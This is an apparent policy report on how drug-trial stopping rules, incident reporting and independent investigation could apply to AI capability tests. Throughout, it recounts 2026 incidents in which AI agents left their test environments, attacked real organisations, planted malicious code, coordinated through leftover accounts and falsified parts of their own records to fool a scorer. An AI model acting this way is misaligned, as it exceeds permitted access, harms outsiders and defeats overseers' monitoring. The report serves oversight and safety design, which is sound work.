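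The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI's staff, because Biotrial had a man in hospital, while OpenAI had a security alert in a test that was supposed to involve attacks, and no known victim. But it is also too kind to them, because the volunteers in Rennes had agreed to take part in a trial, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be involved in the test.

It is also hard to say what stopping would have achieved in either case. The man who died never received the sixth dose, so it cannot have killed him, and nobody knows how much it added to the others' injuries. OpenAI's repairs in early July failed to keep the agents in. Stopping on 27 June might have led to a more thorough investigation, or only to an earlier restart.

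The evidence is also weaker on OpenAI's side. French inspectors examined Biotrial's conduct on a minister's orders and contradicted the experts on an important point, whereas everything public about the OpenAI staff's reasoning comes from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) takes its account of the decision from the company's report, so it is not an independent check.

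OpenAI has a new rule on pausing after a severe alert. It is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond quickly. The equivalent in the Rennes trial would have been a rule that nobody took another dose until a doctor had telephoned the hospital.

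## Statistical stopping rules, applied to capability tests

The Rennes trial protocol required staff to stop if half of a group had severe reactions, so it did not require them to stop when one man was in a coma. Statisticians have worked on better ways to set such limits since the 1960s, but capability testers have barely started to do the same.

### The committee that sees the results

In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it also makes it hard for them to tell whether the drug is doing harm. A data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts, can check for harm by reviewing the results as they come in. It then recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*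 (2024), a draft guidance document, the committee is often the only group that sees unblinded data, which show how the people on the drug are doing compared with those on the placebo.

A committee usually has three to nine members, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year, according to the University of Washington's lecture slides *Interim Monitoring* (2023). The sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, generally appoints the members. The FDA advises sponsors not to choose people who have a financial stake in the outcome or strong views about the treatment.

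The sponsor is a poor judge of its own drug, so it does not decide alone whether to stop the trial. If it knew the interim results, it might also change how it ran the trial in ways that biased the final result. The sponsor still makes the final decision on stopping, but it almost always follows the committee's recommendation.

The FDA requires a data monitoring committee only for some emergency trials in which patients cannot give consent. It doubts that a committee is practical in a short trial, and suggests planned pauses before each dose increase, or an independent monitor who can act quickly. Capability tests have the same timing problem. AISI's agents took all 19 of their out-of-scope actions within four days, so a single outside monitor on call would have been more useful than a committee that met twice a year.

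### Why repeated looks mislead

To compare two groups, statisticians calculate a z-score, which is the difference between the groups divided by the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce. If a drug has no effect, a score beyond 1.96 in either direction occurs 5% of the time, and researchers conventionally treat such a score as a sign of a real effect. In a trial of the drug AZT in pregnant women with HIV, after 363 births, 13 babies in the AZT group had the virus, compared with 40 in the placebo group, for a z-score of 4.03.

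The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single look at the data. If a committee looks repeatedly and stops the first time the score passes 1.96, the risk rises to 8.3% with two equally spaced looks and 14.2% with five. Five separate trials would carry a risk of about 23%, but the risk is lower for five looks at one trial because they share much of their data. If the committee could keep looking for ever, a false alarm would be certain. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe demonstrated the problem in 1969, according to SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, a manual for statistical software.

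The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the risk over the whole trial stays at 5%. In 1977 Pocock proposed using the same higher threshold every time. In 1979 O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and comes down. The table gives the z-scores each method requires in a trial with five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
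| 1 | 2.413 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.413 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.413 | 2.04 |

Each O'Brien–Fleming figure is the first one divided by the square root of the number of the look. By the last look the bar is close to the ordinary 1.96, so the early looks make the final test only slightly stricter. Under Pocock's method, which Pocock himself recommends against, a final score of 2.2 would fail, although it would have been convincing if nobody had looked earlier. The trial needs more people to make up for this higher final bar. In one of the slides' examples, each group needs 165 people if nobody looks early. With four looks, each group needs 168 with an O'Brien–Fleming type of boundary and 195 with a Pocock type.

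A more flexible method, which Lan and DeMets published in 1983, divides the 5% across the committee's looks as the trial proceeds. The committee can look at the data at irregular intervals and need not fix the number of looks in advance, but the results must not influence when it looks. The method is therefore unsuitable for a review that starts with an alarm, as AISI's did on 28 July. Testers could use these boundaries in planned reviews between the stages of a test, but they need a different kind of rule for alarms.

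### Stopping sooner for harm

Committees require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Stopping for benefit should require strong evidence because a false finding could lead many future patients to take a useless drug. To stop for harm, a committee only has to conclude that continuing is no longer fair to the people in the trial, even if it hasn't settled whether the drug is dangerous. The FDA allows exceptions, for instance when a benefit also seems to be emerging and the committee needs a more precise measure of the harm to weigh against it.

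The University of Washington slides describe the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose committee found harm hard to believe. In the 1980s, many doctors were sure that suppressing irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives, and some thought it unethical to withhold a drug that had steadied a patient's heartbeat. The investigators proposed to test only for benefit. The committee added a stopping boundary for harm, but chose not to know which group was taking the drugs.

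In September 1988 the committee saw that 19 of 571 patients in one group had died suddenly or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 576 in the other. It did not yet know which group was taking the drugs and which the placebo, and it decided to continue the trial in either case. By April 1989 there had been 48 such cases, 35 of them in the first group. The committee then asked which group that was and learned that it was the one taking the drugs.

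The committee then stopped two of the three drugs. The September figures would have crossed its boundary for harm if the boundary had been in force. In the seven months between the two meetings, the drug group had another 16 deaths or cardiac arrests and the placebo group another 10. The slides conclude that committees should know which group is which, because members who don't know fall back on what they already believe. For the follow-up trial of the third drug, the committee accepted a 5% risk of wrongly finding harm but only a 2.5% risk of wrongly finding benefit. That trial also ended early, after 15 cases in the drug group and 3 in the placebo group during the first two weeks of treatment.

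Reviewers of a hacking test also expect to see attacks, and that expectation can mislead them. The argument for a low bar for stopping is stronger for them than for doctors, because the people at risk are outsiders who never agreed to take part. A false alarm also does less damage, because testers can often pause their agents, check what happened and start again the same day, whereas stopping a drug trial usually ends it for good.

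### How many violations should have stopped AISI's test

AISI found out-of-scope actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Suppose it had decided beforehand to tolerate them in 1% of runs. At that rate, it would expect one or two bad runs, and the chance of exactly k bad runs is C(122, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(122−k), where C(122, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of 122. The chances of zero to three bad runs add up to 96.5%, so four or more would occur about 3.5% of the time. If AISI had set its limit at four, it would have had a false alarm in fewer than one test in 20, which is roughly the standard in drug trials. At the same 1% rate, ten or more bad runs would occur about once in two million tests.

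Staff could check this limit after every run without raising the risk of a false alarm. Unlike a z-score, which can cross a boundary and then fall back, a count of bad runs never falls, so a count that reaches four early will still be at least four after the last run. The rule is slow to respond if trouble starts early, though. AISI could have added a second limit of two bad runs in the first ten and still kept the total risk of a false alarm below 4%.

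Even if none of the 122 runs had gone out of scope, AISI could not have concluded that it had met its 1% standard. The 95% upper limit on the true rate of out-of-scope runs would still have been about 2.4%, because at that rate 122 clean runs in a row happen about 5% of the time. AISI would have needed about 300 clean runs to conclude that it had met the standard.

The total also hides a large difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two out-of-scope actions both came from one of its 35 runs, so the other nine bad runs must have been among Mythos 5's 43. That is 21% of Mythos 5's runs, compared with 3% for Sol and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. If AISI had applied the same 1% standard to Mythos 5 alone, three bad runs would have been enough to stop. A reviewer who sees only the total is in a similar position to the heart trial's committee, which did not know who was taking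 the drugs.

### Why counting break-ins is too slow

In July, Anthropic found that a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. (This excludes the seventh run, found in August, because it came from transcripts outside that search.) At this rate, the chance of at least one break-in during a campaign of 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000, or about 35%. Six events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Its 95% range is about one in 64,000 to one in 11,000, which gives a range of 14% to 60% for the campaign.

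A tester might tolerate one break-in as bad luck and stop at the second. At Anthropic's rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, about 35% of 10,000-run campaigns would have a victim, but this rule would stop only about 7% of campaigns. Stopping at the first break-in would be better, but somebody would already have been harmed. A clean record is also of little use, because a tester would need about 70,000 runs without a break-in to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 23,500.

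These calculations assume that testers notice a break-in when it happens. But Anthropic did not find the earliest of its July incidents for about three months, and a count of break-ins would have stayed at zero throughout that time. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

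### Stopping at the first warning

A stopping rule for rare harms therefore has to use precursors, which are events that tend to come before the harm and are more common or easier to spot. In a sealed test, the obvious precursor is the first unexpected connection to the internet.

In OpenAI's timeline, a rule that stopped everything at the first connection, on 26 May, would have applied 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. But that connection happened during training, so a rule that covered only capability tests would have missed it. The narrower rule would still have given three days' warning, because agents in the resumed tests were online by 8 July.

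One unexpected connection can be enough to stop a test, for a reason that the FDA guidance explains for drugs. Heart attacks are common among older people, so a single one in a trial of older patients proves little, and the committee has to compare the two groups. But doctors can judge from a single case of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, whether the drug probably caused it. Attacks in a hacking test are common, like heart attacks in older patients, so one attack proves little. A sealed sandbox should have no unexpected connections, so testers can stop at the first one without calculating anything.

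AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so it would have needed a different precursor as its signal to stop. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside network services, and Mythos 5 had false identities. Neither agent needed these accounts or identities to download tools. A good point to stop would have been when an agent first opened an account on an outside service.

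Rules based on precursors will give more false alarms than rules based on harm. Testers can tolerate this if each pause is short, but people who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about its training environments. Stopping only for a few precursors that have almost no innocent explanation would be better than stopping for everything unusual.

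Nobody can list every precursor in advance. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, suggests a broader rule under which testers reassess what an agent can do, and whether the test should continue, whenever it acquires a new ability. This could catch problems that no list included, but it needs a monitor that can recognise a new ability.

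### Where the mathematics fails

Both worked examples treat runs as independent, like coin tosses, but some runs influenced others. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, with instructions for using accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so Sol's one bad run was partly a result of the other agent's.

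If AISI's ten bad runs had started from only three separate points, they would have counted as three independent events, below the limit of four. Three or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Anthropic's figure has a similar weakness, because four of its six runs attacked the same company. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents instead of six, which lowers the estimated chance of a break-in during 10,000 runs from 35% to 19%.

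Dependence between runs weakens the statistical evidence, but it is also a good reason to stop a test. When agents can pick up what others have left behind, one bad run makes later ones more likely, so a test can get worse quickly. Testers should treat unplanned contact between agents as a precursor, whatever the agents are discussing.

A simple count also gives every violation the same weight, however severe. In one of its two actions in AISI's test, Sol tried to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted the server. Mythos 5, by contrast, tried to plant malicious code in software that real people use. A limit of four bad runs would have allowed three such attempts before anybody had to stop. The limit should be one for attacks on real people or organisations, and counts are useful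 only for minor violations.

Rates also change from one model to the next. Anthropic's rate of one in 23,500 comes from a mix of models and tests in one period, and there is no reason to expect a more capable model to have the same rate.

### Stopping because the test has its answer

A committee can also stop a trial because the trial has answered its question, either with strong evidence that the drug works or for futility, when there is almost no chance of showing a benefit. Similarly, testers may stop because a model has reached a capability threshold, or because they think they have ruled that out. After a capability stop, the developer has to decide what safeguards the model needs, whereas after a safety stop, testers have to repair the containment before they can resume.

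It is harder to show that a model can't reach a threshold than to show that it has, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart gave. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, and that limit applies only to the tools and computing power the testers used. Testers can set a budget in advance and report that the model did not reach the threshold within it, but they can't stop a test for futility as confidently as investigators can stop a drug trial.

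Some events call for both kinds of stop. After the Hugging Face break-in, people disagreed about whether the models had crossed OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Tyler Johnson, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading they had, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this. A break-in is evidence of what a model can do as well as a failure of containment, so a developer that reports one should also say whether the model has crossed a threshold.

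OpenAI's safety framework also sets a condition for ending a capability stop. After a Critical finding, development stops "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard", as quoted in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The post calls this condition circular, which seems fair because OpenAI wrote the standard and also judges whether it has met it. As quoted, the condition also requires OpenAI only to specify the safeguards, not to put them in place.

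Anthropic has moved away from fixed capability stops. In February 2026 it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework. The policy's central pledge had been to stop training new models unless Anthropic could guarantee certain safety measures in advance, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. The new version dropped the hard tripwires that went with that pledge. Anthropic has a strict rule for ending a single test run but no longer has one for halting development.

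### Who may halt a test

The policies the three organisations published in August 2026 differ on what should trigger a halt and whether a person has to order it.

| Where the rule applies | What triggers a halt | Who or what stops the activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests and training | A severe alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | The safety, security and research teams |
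| Anthropic's own tests | An aggressive attempt to probe or escape the environment, or unexpected internet access | A classifier, which then alerts a person |
| Outside tests of Anthropic's unreleased models | Any action outside the stated scope | The evaluator's monitor, which also alerts a person |
| AISI's tests | An out-of-scope action | A live monitor that can flag or block the action |

OpenAI's rule is the broadest. It requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for any use of Astra with tools. But Anthropic's triggers fit the statistics better, since they include the first unexpected connection.

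Neither Anthropic's nor AISI's rule covers the whole series of runs. On 28 July, AISI went beyond ending a single run. It stopped all related tests and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. That was probably the right decision, but AISI made it during an incident. If the limit had been written beforehand, staff would not have had to judge how far to go.

These rules cover stopping a run in more detail than restarting it. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

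None of these arrangements includes outsiders who, like a data monitoring committee, see the results during the test and have a duty to recommend stopping. OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside investigators access to transcripts, but only after the incidents. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's review of the Hugging Face break-in, but it is OpenAI's own committee, whereas members of a data monitoring committee should have no significant connection to the sponsor beyond their committee work.

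An outside monitor would be too slow to stop an agent within minutes, but software could halt the test and the monitor could then advise on whether to restart it. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because developers may not want an outsider to read the transcripts of an unreleased model. Drug companies have the same worry and handle it with written agreements. An outsider's advice would have been most useful to OpenAI just before it restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, when there was time to ask.

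## Reporting duties and independent investigation

An outside adviser could have questioned OpenAI's restart on 7 July only if someone outside the company had known about the alert of 27 June. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI told no one outside the company about the alert, and probably no law required it to. In a US drug trial, the company has to report an unexpected life-threatening reaction within a week, even if it thinks the problem is under control.

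### What unreported reactions cost in 1999

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, volunteered for a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Researchers gave him a weakened virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

FDA inspectors then found that earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the protocol required the trial to stop. The researchers had not stopped it or promptly told the FDA. The US Justice Department later alleged that they had also misrepresented these findings to regulators, and the university settled the case in 2005 without admitting the allegation.

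Gene therapists elsewhere were using similar viruses. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked for their records, it learned of 691 serious adverse events (harmful occurrences, whether or not the treatment caused them). NIH rules required researchers to report these events promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Many of the patients were already very ill, so the treatment may have caused few of the events, but nobody could look for a pattern in the 652 that weren't reported promptly.

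Gelsinger's case is unusually clear because the protocol already contained a rule that should have stopped the trial before he was dosed. A prompt report would have given the FDA a chance to enforce that rule. The researchers had a duty to report, but it did not protect Gelsinger because nobody was checking whether they did.

### Who must report what, and how soon

eCFR's *IND safety reporting* requires a drug company to report any reaction that is serious, unexpected and plausibly caused by the drug. The company usually has 15 days after determining that a reaction qualifies, but if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening, it has seven days after first receiving the information. It must send the report to the FDA and to every doctor it supplies with the drug for a trial, so people testing the same drug elsewhere learn about the danger. A similar duty would have required Irregular to tell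 all its customers about the open internet connection at once.

The drug rules make an exception for outcomes that a trial is designed to measure. If a trial counts deaths, the company reports them as its protocol sets out, unless there is evidence that the drug caused a particular death in an unexpected way. The same distinction would suit capability tests, where only an attack that leaves the cyber range would need a separate report.

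Laboratories have two sets of rules, the select-agent regulations and the NIH Guidelines. The NIH Guidelines cover recombinant DNA work at institutions that receive NIH funding for it. Authorised firms in the FCA's sandbox must report serious problems to the FCA under its general rule.

For AI, the main US text is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act.

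| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug trials | Serious, unexpected reaction that the drug may have caused | FDA and the doctors testing the drug | 15 days; 7 if fatal or life-threatening | Generally nothing while the drug is unapproved |
| NIH Guidelines | Significant problem, violation, accident or illness | NIH | 30 days; immediately for certain spills and exposures | Reports on request, under freedom-of-information law |
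| Select agents | Release past the primary barriers, or exposure of a worker | CDC or the Department of Agriculture | Immediately, then a written form within 7 days | Yearly totals |
| FCA sandbox | Matters that could seriously harm customers, among others | FCA | Immediately | Nothing, unless the FCA takes public action |
| SB 53 | One of four "critical safety incidents" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 |
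| RAISE Act | The same four incidents | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly report by the office |
| EU code | Serious incident involving a model that poses systemic risk | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Nothing routinely |

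The drug, laboratory and FCA rules all cover events during a test because they regulate testing or research. SB 53 also covers unreleased models, at least on paper, because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10^26 operations). It is less clear whether the EU code does. The AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's research model was never on any market. But Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, and that might be enough to bring such an incident under the code.

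A deadline also depends on what starts the clock. A seven-day deadline counted from the 27 June alert would have expired on 4 July, a week before the first break-in at Hugging Face. A fifteen-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the break-ins were already under way. If the clock started only when the company decided that an event qualified, it might never have started, because OpenAI's on-call staff had judged the activity tolerable. All of this assumes a rule that requires reporting an agent's takeover of an internal service, and none of the three AI rules clearly does.

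### Why SB 53 did not apply

Three of the four types of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and loss of control of a model, if they result in death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

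The fourth trigger requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This is reasonable, because otherwise a developer that tested for deception might have to report each time a test found it. The exclusion applies only to the fourth trigger and only to tests designed to elicit deception, so Mission Local is wrong to describe the reporting duty as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

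ExploitGym tests hacking, so the exclusion probably would not have excused OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena (2026) agree in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, and think the catastrophic-risk condition is the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited. An Office of Emergency Services official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

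He was speaking 16 days before Wijk and colleagues reported that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Their finding makes it easier to argue that there was deception than it was in July, when Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything. But the agents seem to have been trying mainly to fool an automatic scorer, and someone would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

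Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that SB 53 requires a report only once the developer knows that a model deceived someone or has become more dangerous, when a report should help the government work that out. The same problem will arise in New York and in Illinois, whose SB 315 uses the same definition.

The duty also falls only on companies that train frontier models. A contractor such as Irregular or a government evaluator such as AISI would not have to report an incident in its own test environment, though any member of the public may send in a report.

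The state would learn little even about a reportable incident. The form covers the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short, plain description of it and whether it involved internal use of a model. In a drug trial, the FDA can respond to a report by demanding any further data it considers necessary, and the company has 15 days to supply it.

SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. According to Counsel Stack, the state may share them with the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security when it does. ZwillGen puts the maximum penalty for a large developer that breaks the law at $1 million per violation, which is unlikely to deter a company of OpenAI's size.

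Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report events that change what the government or the public understands about the risks. These would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in hacking or biology, and failures of safety or security measures. To limit the burden, a company still dealing with an incident could send a simple notice first and a full account later. Their test seems better than SB 53's, but regulators would have to define "unexpected", because new models routinely behave in ways some people did not expect.

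*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's approach of trusting companies to manage their own risks while letting the government check their claims, but adds that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed.

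### The voluntary commitments

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary participation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed a voluntary framework in early August 2026 for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks before they are released. Because the framework is about what a model can do, it will most likely increase the number of dangerous tests, and developers will still need a separate rule for reporting tests that go wrong.

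In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. An auditor could usefully check whether a company logs its incidents and acts on them. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and none of the six signatories is an independent evaluator.

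The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, comes closest to a reporting scheme. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. But it sets no deadlines, and Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web. Models from both companies attacked real companies during tests in 2026.

### Near misses and the people who report them

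A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents, but three of SB 53's four reporting triggers exclude them. There were many in the summer of 2026. For example, OpenAI's agents reached the internet weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, and a maintainer rejected malicious code that AISI's agent had submitted. Near misses are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so they give investigators more to learn from, with less harm done.

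The best-known scheme is in US aviation. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before it shares anything. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes.

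Good evidence that near-miss reporting reduces accidents is hard to find. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, and no randomized trial has compared airlines with and without a reporting scheme.

There is better evidence that protecting people who report incidents leads to more reports. In 2001, Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and largely free of punishment. Reports of aircraft passing too close together rose from about 15 a year to more than 40, presumably because controllers were reporting a larger share of incidents.

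Reporting schemes can still miss most incidents. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' incident systems had captured only about 14% of the cases in which care harmed Medicare patients, often because staff had not recognised the harm as something to report. OpenAI's on-call staff had a similar difficulty in June, and a promise of immunity would not have helped. They needed a list of events to report whether or not they thought them worth reporting, such as any unexpected connection out of a sealed test.

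SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who tells the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But Tech Policy Press notes that only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are covered. An engineer who maintains a package service may well not be covered.

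Outside evaluators are worse off. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, they get no protection from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. This is a serious gap for capability tests because an evaluator may be the first to see that something has gone wrong, but it depends on developers for access to their models and often for its income.

Companies have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, including the risk of being sued. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to it. OpenAI had published much of what the public knows about the incident, so the lawsuit may discourage other developers from disclosing embarrassing things they find in their transcripts.

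This is a reason to treat near misses separately and give developers who report them some of the protection that pilots have. Developers should not be immune when their models break into somebody's systems, just as an airline is not immune after a crash. A smaller step, which would take almost no effort, is to follow the drug rules, which state that a company can file a safety report without admitting that its drug caused the harm.

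### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

After a regulator receives an incident report, somebody has to find out why the incident happened. METR, the AI evaluation group, published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

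Under the proposal, investigators would establish what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, such as training runs that rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would deal with it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

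Wijk and colleagues carried out one of the narrower inquiries. Two of the three researchers were METR staff, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started the same evening. The plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the earlier activity in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions. At OpenAI's request, one was whether the ExploitGym exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. They also agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had investigated and responded.

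OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It used this power to remove some details of how the research model was trained and used, and to limit the report to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the researchers' private report to OpenAI. The researchers state at the top of the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

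METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts, a contribution it values at roughly $400,000. Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

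### Why METR calls it a good precedent

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent", with good reason. OpenAI let them in while its own investigation was still under way, eight days after it went public. Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions in some depth. On the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After the team complained of gaps in a draft, OpenAI provided many more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The team estimates that these covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board in the main week.

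A company that only wanted good publicity could have stopped after the first visit. The report was also unflattering and contradicted OpenAI's account of why the agents had attacked Hugging Face.

But the researchers write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Even honest investigators face this pressure when they depend on developers to invite them back.

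### The case for an investigator with legal powers

The clearest example of the inquiry's limits is the decision on 27 June to let the run continue. The date falls within the period that OpenAI allowed, but staff's reasons for the decision were out of scope. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had written little about OpenAI's failings as an organisation. In Rennes, by contrast, the three failings that the French inspectors called major were all failings of the organisations involved. The inspectors could look for these because a minister had sent them and neither Bial nor Biotrial had any say in what they examined.

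Fortune (2026) makes a similar comparison with air crashes, citing Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who argues that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune concludes that AI needs a regulator that can investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. A letter to OpenAI published by Capitol Releases (2026) asked whether the company had withheld any information from METR and Redwood. It also quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while", a subject that was outside the inquiry's permitted scope.

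Even with legal powers, a new government agency would struggle to find people who can interpret thousands of agent transcripts, and it would probably have been slower than METR to start. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, deals with its shortage of expertise by having the manufacturer's engineers take part, but the board decides what to investigate and writes the conclusions. An AI investigator could use METR's researchers and OpenAI's own staff in the same way.

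California's attorney general already has some of these powers and used them to subpoena OpenAI before filing suit, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The case may well reveal who at OpenAI knew what, and when. But a lawsuit is a poor way to learn how to prevent the next incident, because its purpose is to establish liability, which gives the company a strong reason to volunteer as little as possible. After a plane crash, US law separates the two purposes by barring courts from admitting the safety board's report as evidence in a claim for damages.

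State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack, though he is not a neutral judge of his own work. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits. An audit might have caught OpenAI's unclear rules on who could stop a run, but it would have fallen in the few weeks between the first warnings and the break-in only by luck.

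The most valuable evidence, the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, may still exist. METR's proposal depends on investigators being able to run the models involved, but Wijk and colleagues could not query this one. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. If OpenAI has kept the encrypted copy, an investigator with the power to demand it could test whether the model would do the same again in a sealed, supervised environment.

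## Fintech sandboxes and legal permission for testers

Investigators and courts look at a test only after something has gone wrong, but the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) agrees terms with each firm in its regulatory sandbox before the firm takes on any customers. The terms set how many customers the test may involve, what happens if they lose money, and how the firm will end the test early if necessary. No such agreement covered the outsiders that AI agents attacked in 2026.

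### Getting into the sandbox and out again

The FCA first took applications in June 2016. A firm has to meet five criteria: its product must be meant for the UK financial market, be genuinely new, offer consumers a clear benefit, need a sandbox test, and be ready for one. Under the FCA's application guide, having done little or no testing beforehand counts against a firm, as does a product that looks designed to get round regulation.

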